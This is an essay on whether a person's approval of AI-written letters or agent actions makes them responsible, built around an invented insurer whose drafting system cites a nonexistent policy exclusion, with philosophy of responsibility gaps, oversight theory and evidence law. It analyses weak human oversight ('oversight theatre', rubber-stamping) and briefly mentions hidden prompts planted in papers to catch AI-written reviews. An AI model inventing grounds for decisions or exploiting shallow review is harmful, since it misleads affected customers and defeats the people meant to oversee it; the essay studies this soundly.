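# Whether human sign-off on AI output creates real responsibility or only plausible deniability

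## What sign-off on AI output is and what responsibility can mean

Sign-off on AI output is a person's recorded approval of text an AI system has written or an action it is about to take. The signer is whoever gives the approval, whether or not they examined what they approved. Companies, hospitals and public agencies rely on sign-off because it seems to keep a person responsible for a machine's work. The social psychologist Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that it is fast becoming the default safeguard in American government. Spatola distrusts the reasoning behind it, which is that accountability stays where it was as long as the system assists and a person reviews.

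Allstate, a big US insurer, already uses AI writing on a large scale. Kell (2025) reported in *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI to make insurance policy* that all 14,000 employees who investigate claims use an AI writing tool, and that generative AI helps word the 50,000 messages customers receive each day. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025) quoted the chief executive as saying that 15,000 customer service agents use AI for claims emails.

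An invented case, more extreme than anything known about Allstate, illustrates the difficulties. An AI system drafts letters informing an insurance company's customers whether their claims will be paid and why. An employee approves 300 of these letters in a 7.5-hour day, which gives her 90 seconds for each. One letter wrongly refuses a claim for a burst pipe, citing an exclusion that is not in the customer's policy. The customer believes the letter, cannot afford the repair, and falls ill after a winter in a damp house.

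A one-page letter takes about a minute to read, so an employee with ninety seconds has half a minute left to open the policy and compare. Nobody can tell from the approval log whether she did. If she had clicked 300 times without reading a word, the log would look the same, and she would still have been right 299 times. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. For comparison, if Allstate's 14,000 claims employees sent all 50,000 daily messages themselves, each would send fewer than four a day.

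### What an approval can consist of

The employee's name may appear at the bottom of each letter, so the customer knows whom to ask. In a licensed profession such as engineering, she might also add a seal, and by approving the work she would risk a licence that a body outside the company can revoke.

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks as well as write, and people often sign off on their work with a click. The agent prepares to make a payment or close a file, then waits for someone to press a button. The signer is approving an action rather than a text, and the person it affects may never learn that anyone approved it. This kind of sign-off predates today's agents. In 2015, Tesla proposed that a driver should "sign off" on an automated lane change by clicking the turn signal, an example the anthropologist Elish (2019) discusses in *Moral Crumple Zones*.

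The least conspicuous form of sign-off is using the text without comment, as when the employee pastes the draft into her own email or a manager files it with a regulator. Neither separately approves the text, but other people infer approval from its use. Someone can sign off in any of these ways, including by signing and sealing the letter, without having read it.

### Causing, answering, deserving blame and being liable

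Saying that the employee "is responsible" for the wrong letter could mean that she caused the harm, that she has to answer for it, that she deserves blame, or that the law can make her pay. Everyday speech obscures how easily one of these can be true without the others.

Her click caused the harm in the ordinary sense that the letter would not have gone out without it. The model's error and the manager's decision to set the pace at 300 a day also caused it, so identifying the causes does little to help the customer decide whom to pursue.

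A person is answerable for something when others can fairly ask her to explain and justify it, whether or not she is to blame. The customer or a supervisor may fairly ask the employee why she approved a refusal that rested on a missing clause. She would have an excellent answer if a colleague had attached the wrong policy to the file and she had read the letter closely against that policy and found that they matched. She would still have caused the harm and be answerable for her approval, but she would not be to blame. Blameworthiness requires a fault, and philosophers usually add that the person must have had some control over the outcome and must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing.

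Now suppose the system sends every letter at noon, whether or not she approves it, and her click only adds a line to the log. Her approval did not cause the harm, but she still said the letter was fit to send, and she can be asked why.

Fault without harm is more common than either. If she read nothing all day, she was as careless with the 299 correct letters as with the wrong one, yet none of those 299 customers has anything to complain about. Even with the wrong letter, her carelessness may not have caused the harm, because the missing clause might have been so hard to spot that a careful reader with 90 seconds would also have approved the letter. She would still be at fault for not reading it.

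Rules complicate blame further. In the classic picture of bureaucracy, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, officials give up much of their discretion in exchange for little or no blame when their decisions follow the rules. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, stress that this bargain requires the chain of accountability to continue to the people with legitimate authority over the rules. If the company's own procedure prescribes 90 seconds a letter, the employee can offer a similar defense, but the customer's question then passes to whoever wrote the procedure.

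Liability is legal exposure to damages, penalties or discipline, and it has its own rules. The customer's contract is with the insurer, not the employee, so her claim for the unpaid money is against the company. The employee could be clearly careless and still owe her nothing under that contract. An organisation can also be liable when nobody has proved fault. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of automation in American aviation, describes *Nelson v. American Airlines*, a 1968 case in which a malfunctioning autopilot threw an airliner into a violent manoeuvre and injured a passenger. The jury found that the airline had not been careless. A California appeals court reversed the decision because the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable.

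### Two ways to deny

A person or organisation has plausible deniability when they can credibly say that they did not know or did not decide. Sign-off can give it both to the person who signs and to the organisations involved. The employee can say that the system wrote the letter. The insurer and the firm that developed the model can say that a person approved it, and the firm might point to an instruction that users should check every draft.

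Both statements are true, which makes them hard to dispute, but each gives a cause in reply to a question about who should answer for what happened. A customer who accepts both has nobody left to ask. The book-chapter version of *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* distinguishes causes from responsibility by noting that a technology can be a key part of the explanation of an event, while its bearing on anyone's moral responsibility is much more complicated.

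One version of this manoeuvre is called agency laundering. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a person who obscures their moral responsibility by enlisting a technology or process to act, and who lets it forestall other people's demands for an account. The employee who says "the system wrote it" is the obvious example, but the definition also covers processes such as approval procedures. An insurer that set up an approval step it knew to be empty, and then cited that step to turn complaints away, would fit the description as well as the employee does.

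Allstate has given two conflicting accounts of who writes its customer emails. Its chief information officer told the *Wall Street Journal* that claims agents still check the emails for accuracy but no longer write them. After the website Futurism repeated this, a spokesperson objected that employees "are responsible for drafting and sending all customer emails" and may choose to use AI for clarity (Tangermann, *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec*). No harmful email was at issue, and the spokesperson may only have been correcting what they saw as an error. But if one of the emails did do harm, the employee's responsibility would depend heavily on whether she had written it or only checked the machine's text.

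Schmitz and Bryson call such gaps "ethics sinks", constructs in which responsibility dissipates. They argue that the gaps come from design decisions about the technology and the institution that deploys it, and are not an inevitable result of using AI. In the insurance case, people chose the quota and what the log would record. Those choices can also be evidence against the company. A log that shows a human approval every 90 seconds is evidence that a person approved each letter, but also of how little time the company gave her.

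### The moral crumple zone

Elish describes how a person in the employee's position can become a *moral crumple zone*, someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails even though they had limited control over its behaviour. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology. Elish adds that someone can end up in this role without anyone planning it.

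The idea grew out of her earlier work with Hwang on autopilots. Almost from the start, reporters had greeted autopilots as replacements for the pilot. In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic on a program of punched cards while most of the crew played cards and read. Yet legal responsibility mostly stayed with the pilots instead of moving to the designers. Federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and ... the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the wake of a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for failing to switch on the autopilot and misusing other instruments. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that a crew had switched off an autopilot without noticing, through an unguarded switch, but the manufacturer won because its manual had warned of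 the danger. Manufacturers sometimes lost, as Piper Aircraft did when there was enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned, but a crash usually destroys such evidence. Elish and Hwang called the human operator a "liability sponge". The label is a little loose, since by their own account the airline usually shared the pilot's legal responsibility.

Elish's 2019 article has two main cases. One is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where press coverage focused on operators who had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The other is Air France Flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them and disconnected, leaving the pilots in a flight mode that lacked the usual protection against a stall. One pilot pulled the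 nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The wings' angle to the oncoming air reached 41 degrees (a stall begins at about 10), and the computer rejected the reading as invalid, which stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

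French investigators listed the crew's responses among several causes, including training and the aircraft's feedback. American headlines led with the pilots. Some reports mentioned only far down that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish argues that a deeper reason for this emphasis is how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over: three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported those figures. If the autopilot meets this standard, then on paper only the pilot can have failed. An insurer that allows its reader 90 seconds a letter could similarly blame the reader for every error that gets through.

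The comparison is limited because the Air France pilots had to rescue a failing aircraft within minutes, whereas the insurance employee sees each letter before it has done any harm and can, at least formally, reject it.

Later events also complicate Elish's main example. A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, but on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Each company received the maximum fine, €225,000. Both deny the charges, and Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) said the 17-year legal battle was likely to continue. The verdict does not refute Elish, who wrote about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and expected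 crumple zones to form in the first days after a highly publicised accident, but it shows that blame can shift after those first days. Her own counterexample supports this point. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had assigned the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

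Her article opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car in March 2018 while walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. An Arizona prosecutor determined that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, 2023). Vasquez may well have been at fault, since federal investigators named her failure as the main cause (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). A person who is at fault can still be a crumple zone if they also take blame that belongs to others.

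### Two questions for the evidence

Arguments for sign-off tend to conflate the claim that it settles who must answer when something goes wrong with the claim that it reduces errors. Either could be true without the other. An insurer could announce that an employee answers for every letter bearing her name. Customers would then know whom to ask, but the letters would be no more accurate. Or the insurer could hire an anonymous second reader who stops most of the bad letters. Fewer customers would suffer, but those who did still wouldn't know whom to pursue.

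The first claim is a matter for moral argument and law, because it concerns what a signature commits a person to and whether that commitment shifts responsibility away from the organisation or merely adds a name. The second needs measurement. Suppose the drafting system gets one letter in 300 wrong. Over 220 working days the employee puts her name to 66,000 letters, however carefully she checks them. Without any check, 220 wrong letters reach customers. If she catches half, 110 do. If she has slipped into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, the number may stay close to 220.

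## Philosophical arguments on whether approval makes a person responsible

Philosophers first discussed this problem for machines that act without human approval, where it may be that nobody is responsible for a machine's mistake. Requiring a person to sign off on the machine's work is a possible remedy. It makes that person responsible only if signing supplies whatever condition for responsibility was missing before.

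### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, although no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines create such gaps. He relied on the usual requirements of control and knowledge, which philosophers call the control condition and the epistemic condition.

Matthias thought that for ordinary machines, the operating manual shows who meets these conditions. The user learns from it what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for that by switching it on. For a candle, common knowledge serves as the manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects that.

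A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory has no such manual. Matthias imagined an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own parameters since installation, so nobody could have predicted what it would do that day. It may be possible to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but that doesn't help the executive, because such a system has to make mistakes to learn.

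Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge of it.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. Its users cannot do so either, because no manual covers behaviour that the machine picks up in use.
4. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
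5. So there are harms for which it is fair to hold nobody responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave more attention than Matthias to why a machine cannot be responsible. He asked who should answer when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime, and he rejected the designers, the commanding officer and the machine. He argued that a machine cannot be held responsible because nobody can punish it. An army could insist that the officer bear responsibility, but he objected that officers would then sometimes be "held entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow added that fighting a war justly requires someone who can justly bear responsibility for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical. Matthias instead expected society to keep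 its learning machines and called for changes in moral practice and legislation.

The argument seems not to apply to the insurance employee, since no letter goes out until she approves it. Matthias considered this kind of approval for a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He wrote that the "trivial solution" would be for a human expert to verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejected this because the program was meant for places that had no expert, and nobody would need the machine if every one came with an expert. He also thought that people cannot supervise some machines because the machines have better information or work too fast, and that supervising others would cost too much.

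Longer reviews would be expensive for the insurer. If the employee spent ten minutes on each letter, she would approve 45 a day instead of 300, and the insurer might as well have her write them. At 90 seconds a letter, she has some control and some knowledge, but perhaps not enough of either. Her sign-off can therefore narrow the responsibility gap without closing it, while still recording her as the person responsible.

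### Replies to the gap argument

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, points out that a responsibility gap exists only when no one is responsible and someone needs to be. No human is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but this isn't a gap because there is no need for anyone to be. Critics of the argument can therefore claim either that someone is responsible or that no one needs to be.

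Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that autonomous weapons leave no gap in responsibility, because the military chain of command already settles who is responsible for what they do. A commander is at fault, for instance, if she deploys a weapon under inadequate rules of engagement or fails to guard against dangers she could foresee. Himmelreich also denies that such gaps exist. Schulzke's argument applies easily to the insurer, which also has a hierarchy. The people who chose the drafting system and set the quota could foresee that a reader with 90 seconds would miss things.

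Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that Tigard regards the standard examples of responsibility gaps as mere accidents, after which we should not look for a culprit. Matthias himself said the same about older technology. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. No one is responsible, and society bears the cost. A defender of the gap has to explain why the elevator case is different.

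The accident reply is less persuasive for the burst-pipe letter. Unlike a sandstorm, the letter gives the customer a reason for refusing her money, and the reason is false. Even if nobody was careless, she can fairly expect someone to tell her why she received the letter.

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but argue that they need not be a problem. Kiener names Königs and Danaher as holding this view, and the title of Danaher's 2022 article links the "virtue" of techno-responsibility gaps to tragic choices. The view has some appeal when every option wrongs somebody, as when a hospital has two patients and one ventilator. It may be a mercy if no doctor has to carry that choice for life. But refusing a valid insurance claim is not a tragic choice, because the insurer had a good alternative, which was to pay.

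### Taking responsibility by signing

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed that a person could close this gap by agreeing to be held responsible. In exchange for the prestige of her office, a senior commander would accept in advance blame and punishment for whatever the autonomous weapons under her command might do, even if only this agreement connected her to a particular killing. They compared her to a patient who takes on the risks of an operation by consenting to it, and to anyone who acquires duties by accepting a job.

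Kiener objects that people cannot make themselves blameworthy by agreeing to be, because blame implies fault. If a commander did everything right, blaming her is inappropriate whatever she signed, and if she was careless, she deserves blame even if she signed nothing. Similarly, people do not become fitting objects of hatred by declaring that they are.

The law sometimes punishes people without fault, which is called strict liability, and Champagne and Tonkens might appeal to it. Kiener thinks it fits their case poorly. Strict liability mostly covers minor offences that carry little stigma, and it usually places the cost of a dangerous activity on those who profit from it. The commander would be accused of war crimes, and she is not the main beneficiary of the weapons. Letting her decide case by case whether to accept liability would be fairer, but if she declined, the responsibility gap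 would remain.

Most of this also applies to the insurance employee. She gains little from approving 300 letters a day, and when she took the job she could not know which of them would be wrong. A clause in her contract declaring her "fully to blame" for every error would not make it true.

In Kiener's view, people can take on answerability by declaration, much as they take on an obligation by promising. A promise creates a new obligation and gives the person who receives it some control, since they can insist on it or release the promiser from it. People who suffer harm have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, and not merely getting one, because the obligation makes the harm a matter between people rather than an insurance claim for a damaged object. Someone who helped to build or use the system can meet that interest by saying "I will answer for this", even after the harm has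 happened. A stranger cannot, and might insult the victim by trying. Kiener also allows organisations to make answerability a condition of certain jobs, because answering is a lighter burden than blame.

Clicking "Approve" fits this model only loosely. To make a promise, a person has to communicate that they are binding themselves, and the click may communicate only that the letter can go out. An insurer that wanted the click to make the employee answerable could label the button something like "I will explain this decision to the customer if asked". It would then have to give the employee time to talk to customers by phone.

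Most people think a promise extracted by threats is not binding, and the same should hold for a signer's duty to answer for what she approves under threat. A quota is much milder pressure, though, and an employee who knowingly took a job with that duty does owe the customer an answer. The pressure only changes what she can say, since having had just 90 seconds to review the output is a decent excuse.

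An ignorant signer is a harder case. Kiener does not demand a sophisticated explanation, and he accepts that a person who did their best may simply have to say so. An employee who cannot judge whether an exclusion applies may still be able to explain why she approved the letter, perhaps because the system had been right every time she checked. That is an honest answer about her approval, but she still cannot tell the customer why the insurer refused the claim, which is what the customer wanted to know. Whether the employee also deserves blame depends on whether she could have found out. Her ignorance is partly her own fault if she could easily have looked up the policy, but the insurer is at fault if it never gave her access to customers' policies.

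### Too many people to ask

Kiener's later work gives the signature less importance, because he came to think that answerability already exists without it. His central example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child despite driving carefully and could not have foreseen or prevented the accident. According to Kiener, the driver is still answerable because he caused the harm and, as a driver, had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. These two conditions are sufficient for what Kiener calls strict moral answerability, which is "strict" because it requires no fault.

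Kiener's argument for this starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent has good reason to take the children to the beach today but fails to, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener argues that the lorry driver, likewise, owes the child's parents an acknowledgement and an account, though he might be able to say little more than that he took every care and it was not enough. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, his disrespect would wrong them further.

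David Shoemaker, a leading theorist of answerability, disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects the quality of their judgment, and the driver judged well and has nothing to change. One could also agree that the driver must speak to the parents but attribute this to decency rather than responsibility. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument, only what he considers the best explanation of what the driver owes. The dispute makes little practical difference to the insurance customer, since on either view she should get an explanation but it won't fix her pipes.

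This matters a great deal for AI, because an AI system usually has many people in the lorry driver's position. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, designed by Carol, speeds up when the sensors detect a clear road. The software sometimes mistakes a brief break in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan both contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against, so both must answer for it. The same reasoning extends to the testers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives, creating what Kiener calls an abundance of responsibility.

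Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, Kiener denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and it may make sense to approach them first, but everyone who contributed is answerable. This undercuts the insurer's defence that "a person approved it", because the employee's click can make her answerable without releasing the manager who set the quota or the firm that built the model.

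Suppose that if the employee had refused to approve the burst-pipe letter, the system would have passed it to a colleague who approves everything. Kiener discusses a similar case, in which Dan's settings make a car accelerate, but a fault in Carol's backup software would have done the same if his settings had not. Only Dan is responsible for the acceleration, because only his settings actually cause it. By that reasoning, the employee is responsible for the letter rather than her colleague, and she can't excuse herself by saying that someone else would have approved it.

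The case is different if the letters go out at noon whatever she clicks. Strict answerability then does not apply to her, though she can still be answerable if her click amounted to a declaration that she would answer for the letter. This is the only situation in which her answerability depends entirely on the signature, and also the only one in which the signature does nothing to protect the customer.

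Kiener acknowledges that a dilemma arises when many people are responsible for the same outcome. Nobody can demand answers from everyone who contributed, and singling out a few of them is arbitrary and unjust. A person who volunteers to answer eases the dilemma by giving others permission to start with her. This may be the best philosophical argument for sign-off, since it gives the customer a named person to question without pretending that the others are innocent. But it works only if the signer has volunteered, and an insurer that prints its most junior employee's name on every letter has singled that employee out instead.

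### Answering for an agent's rules

Signing off on individual outputs makes less sense when an AI agent takes hundreds of small actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research group leader whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approved each one, she would lose the time the agent was supposed to save. She might also miss harm that shows up only across many decisions. Over a week, the agent declines a number of meetings, each for a sensible reason, but a disproportionate share of them are requests for supervision from her own students, who tend to ask at short notice.

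Their proposal moves her work to before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes what they call a normative agenda, which states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules give no clear result, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards, she reads the records for patterns and revises the agenda, for example if the student meetings show that she cares more about supervision than she had written down.

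She is then answerable for the agenda and the inspection, even if she did both well and harm came anyway. Shoemaker would object that nobody can answer for a harm they had no opportunity to prevent. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's response that she had an opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. She first owes an answer, and the question of blame comes later. She may be able to show that the agent was right to decline the meetings, or that she could not reasonably have known about the weakness in her agenda. If she can show neither, she is open to blame. If the agenda was sound and the agent failed to follow it, the system's provider also has to answer.

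Someone who writes an agenda that the agent cannot follow, or keeps logs that she never reads, has not met her obligation. Baum and colleagues concede that their scheme could turn into "oversight theatre", in which documented agendas and inspection records satisfy a regulator and change nothing. They claim only that the scheme makes such theatre easier to spot. But they are firm that if nobody can genuinely oversee a system, the obligation is to postpone using it.

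This suits the insurer's problem better than 300 clicks a day. A claims manager could instruct the system never to refuse a claim under a clause it cannot find in the customer's policy, and she could read a batch of refusals every week. She would then be answerable for the burst-pipe letter without having seen it. But Baum and colleagues confine their account of responsibility to a single person who supervises agents. They leave out cases where several people share the job or the supervisor is an institution, and both are likely at an insurance company.

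### Who stands behind the words

Unlike a skidding car, a false letter tells somebody something. Philosophers of language use the term "speech acts" for things people do by speaking or writing, such as making statements, promises and orders. A person who asserts something commits herself to its truth. If a woman tells her neighbour that the bank is open on Sundays, she owes it to him in particular, not to the town at large, to be right and to have a good reason for thinking so.

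Löhr argues that chatbots open a new kind of gap here. People cannot describe a conversation with a chatbot without saying that it stated or promised something. Stating and promising normally commit someone, but the chatbot does not seem able to bear a commitment. The usual solution in the literature is a proxy account, on which the chatbot speaks for a human or company. Green and Michel, for example, assign ultimate responsibility to the engineers and companies behind the system.

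Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he imagines a future Alexa that adapts to its owner over a year, and its manual includes a warning that it will make mistakes along the way. It wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, and later fails to turn on the oven at six. Amazon would be responsible for a defective product, but this one is working as advertised, and nobody at Amazon made or could have predicted the remark about the sun. So the company's responsibility for the device does not cover everything it tells its owner. Löhr concludes that we must either stretch the notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, which he prefers, or admit that they do not really speak.

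Löhr also thinks that Tigard's accident reply fails for speech, because commitment is part of what makes something a statement. A sceptic could find Löhr's other option less troubling than he does. A broken thermometer, for example, gives false readings without asserting anything, and its owner can describe the situation without difficulty.

Whatever one makes of Alexa, Löhr's gap depends on no human having stood behind the particular sentence. Sign-off supplies a human who might. The insurance letter also resembles the chocolate order more than the remark about the weather, since the insurer is using the system to refuse a claim under its own contract. The insurer is committed to what the letter asserts whether or not an employee approved it. Her approval adds her own word to the company's, at least if the letter presents her as vouching for it and not merely as the clerk who sent it. (Courts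 have tests of their own for when a person adopts a document's contents.)

It seems that an employee can vouch for a letter she has not read. A man who repeats a rumour as fact is committed to its truth even if he never looked into it, because the commitment comes from what he does in front of others, not from what he knows. In the same way, the employee commits herself to the letter's truth by approving it unread. She has also already failed in an obligation to the customer, because she owed them a good reason for believing the letter and does not have one.

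Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, requires more than commitment. Ye's main example is peer review. A reviewer might use AI to polish the wording of criticisms she worked out herself, or to produce criticisms she cannot evaluate. A rule that bans AI or requires its disclosure treats both cases alike. Ye notes that ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts in 2026 to find reviews that broke its ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with them. Detecting that a model was used does not show whether the reviewer could have defended the review.

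According to Ye, a reviewer owns a judgment, even one that a model produced first, if she has assessed it, agrees with it and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper. Otherwise the judgment is "unowned", even though her name is on the form and she remains formally responsible. Ye suggests that institutions identify the decisions that need an owner, such as the final recommendation on a paper, and require someone to be able to explain those decisions and correct them if they prove wrong.

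Ye offers this as a position for discussion and has not tested it, but a supervisor could apply it by picking one of the day's 300 letters, showing the employee the customer's policy, and asking her why the exclusion applies. If she can explain it, she could own the refusal, though she might only have worked out the explanation on the spot. If she cannot, she does not own the refusal, even though she signed the letter.

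### Whether the signer could have done the job

Two further accounts concern the position a person must be in for their oversight to be meaningful. One is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control, which, as Baum and colleagues summarise it, sets two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system's behaviour must vary with the relevant human reasons. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and be in a proper position to bear moral responsibility for it.

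The burst-pipe letter fails the tracking condition because the system refused the claim just as it would have if the policy had contained the exclusion. The tracing condition can be met by someone other than the signer. The employee who signed may never have learned how often the drafting system invents clauses. A manager who has seen the error rates and can change the procedure is a much better candidate, even though she signs no letters. An insurer could therefore satisfy the tracing condition through the manager while its letters carry the name of an employee who doesn't meet it.

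*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs *causal power*, the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and *epistemic access*, sufficient knowledge of the situation she has to decide about. She needs *self-control*, the ability to decide on any of the courses open to her and follow through. She also needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to do what her role is for. On this view, the first three amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, and both come in degrees.

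The employee's causal power depends on what happens when she clicks "Reject". If the system sends the letter anyway, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that is not connected to anything. An option that is merely unattractive is still real. Suppose each letter she queries takes ten minutes of paperwork and her quota stays at 300. Querying ten doubtful letters takes 100 minutes and leaves her 72 seconds for each of the others, about 12 more than she needs to read them. She can stop a bad letter, but each time she does, she has less time to find the next one. Overseers also seem to notice when they have no real choice. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), those without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the crash.

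Epistemic access is her weakest point. To catch the error she must know that the policy lacks the exclusion, and half a minute is rarely long enough to confirm that something is missing from a long document. She needs to know only enough for the decision in front of her, and the insurer could cheaply help by displaying the clause from the customer's own policy beside the letter. A missing clause would then show up as an empty box. Sterz and colleagues also suggest having a person review only selected outputs. If the employee saw only refusals, and these made up a tenth of the letters, she would have 15 minutes for each.

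Sterz and colleagues include the ability to keep paying attention in self-control. If a job is so dull that a normal person can't stay focused, the oversight eventually fails. They list exhaustion and automation bias among the obstacles. A reliable system makes it even harder to stay attentive, because a reader who finds nothing wrong for days learns that nothing happens when she stops looking. After 299 good letters, the employee is unlikely to be fully attentive.

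The reviewer's intentions depend partly on how the insurer treats her. She may care about customers and also want to keep her job. If she has to file a report whenever she overrules the system, she may approve a doubtful letter because she cannot yet prove it is wrong. Bad intentions would not excuse her. An employee who had the time, the policy and a working "Reject" button but did not care would be fully responsible, although her review would be useless as a safeguard. A conscientious colleague's review would also be useless if she had no access to the policies, but it would be unfair to blame her.

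If the definition of epistemic access requires that the signer *has* sufficient knowledge, an employee who approves letters without opening them seems to escape responsibility by knowing nothing. Sterz and colleagues can avoid this result if the relevant knowledge is about her choice whether to read a letter. She knows that letters are sometimes wrong, that she can open the policy with one click and that an unread letter may harm someone, and this is enough to make her responsible for not reading. The traditional epistemic condition avoids the result more directly because it includes what a person should have known. On either account, her ignorance excuses her only to the extent that she could not have corrected it in the time she had.

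The 90 seconds therefore affect her responsibility as well as the error rate. The less time the insurer gives her, the better her excuse and the less her signature is worth to the customer. The manager who set the quota has no such excuse, because she can change the procedure, has the figures, and doesn't have to decide in 90 seconds. On the account of Sterz and colleagues, the manager may be more responsible for the burst-pipe letter than the woman who approved it.

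## When using a document makes its contents one's own statement in court

Philosophers can argue that an employee vouches for a letter by approving it unread. American courts have faced much the same problem, because people often hand over paper documents they have not read and later want to disown them.

Hearsay is a statement someone made outside the courtroom that one side in a lawsuit offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it.

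The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801* (2010) makes an exception for statements that a party offers against its opponent. These include the opponent's own words and, under paragraph (d)(2)(B), other people's statements that the opponent has shown it adopted or believed. Lawyers call the second kind adoptive admissions. If a tenant sends her landlord a plumber's report with the comment "this is exactly right", the landlord can use the report against her as if she had written it.

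The committee that drafted the rule wrote in its notes that such statements need no guarantee of trustworthiness because the party's responsibility for them is enough. It added that knowing a statement's contents "would ordinarily be essential" to adopting it, but that "this is not inevitably so". Its example was someone who adopts X's statements by saying that X is reliable and knows what he is talking about. An employee who tells a customer "our system is always right" comes close to doing the same.

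### The unread appraisal

The leading case on unread documents is the Ninth Circuit's *Transbay Auto Service, Inc. v. Chevron USA Inc* (2015). Chevron owned the land under a San Francisco petrol station and leased it to Transbay, whose sole owner was Mike Tsachres. When Chevron decided to sell, federal law required it to make Transbay a genuine offer at close to market value. Chevron's appraiser valued the property at $2.386 million if a buyer turned it into shops or other commercial space, but at $1.5 million as a petrol station. Chevron asked for $2.375 million without the brand, and Tsachres accepted under protest.

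He then needed a loan, and almost all of the sixteen lenders he approached turned him down. One of them, American California Bank, commissioned an appraisal, and Tsachres gave the appraiser financial information and an interview. The appraiser valued the property at $2.52 million as a working petrol station. The bank still refused the loan, but it gave Tsachres a copy of the appraisal. The chairman of a second bank told him to bring whatever he had, so he brought the appraisal in an envelope. By his account, the chairman offered him the loan on the spot without looking in the envelope. The final paperwork came three days later.

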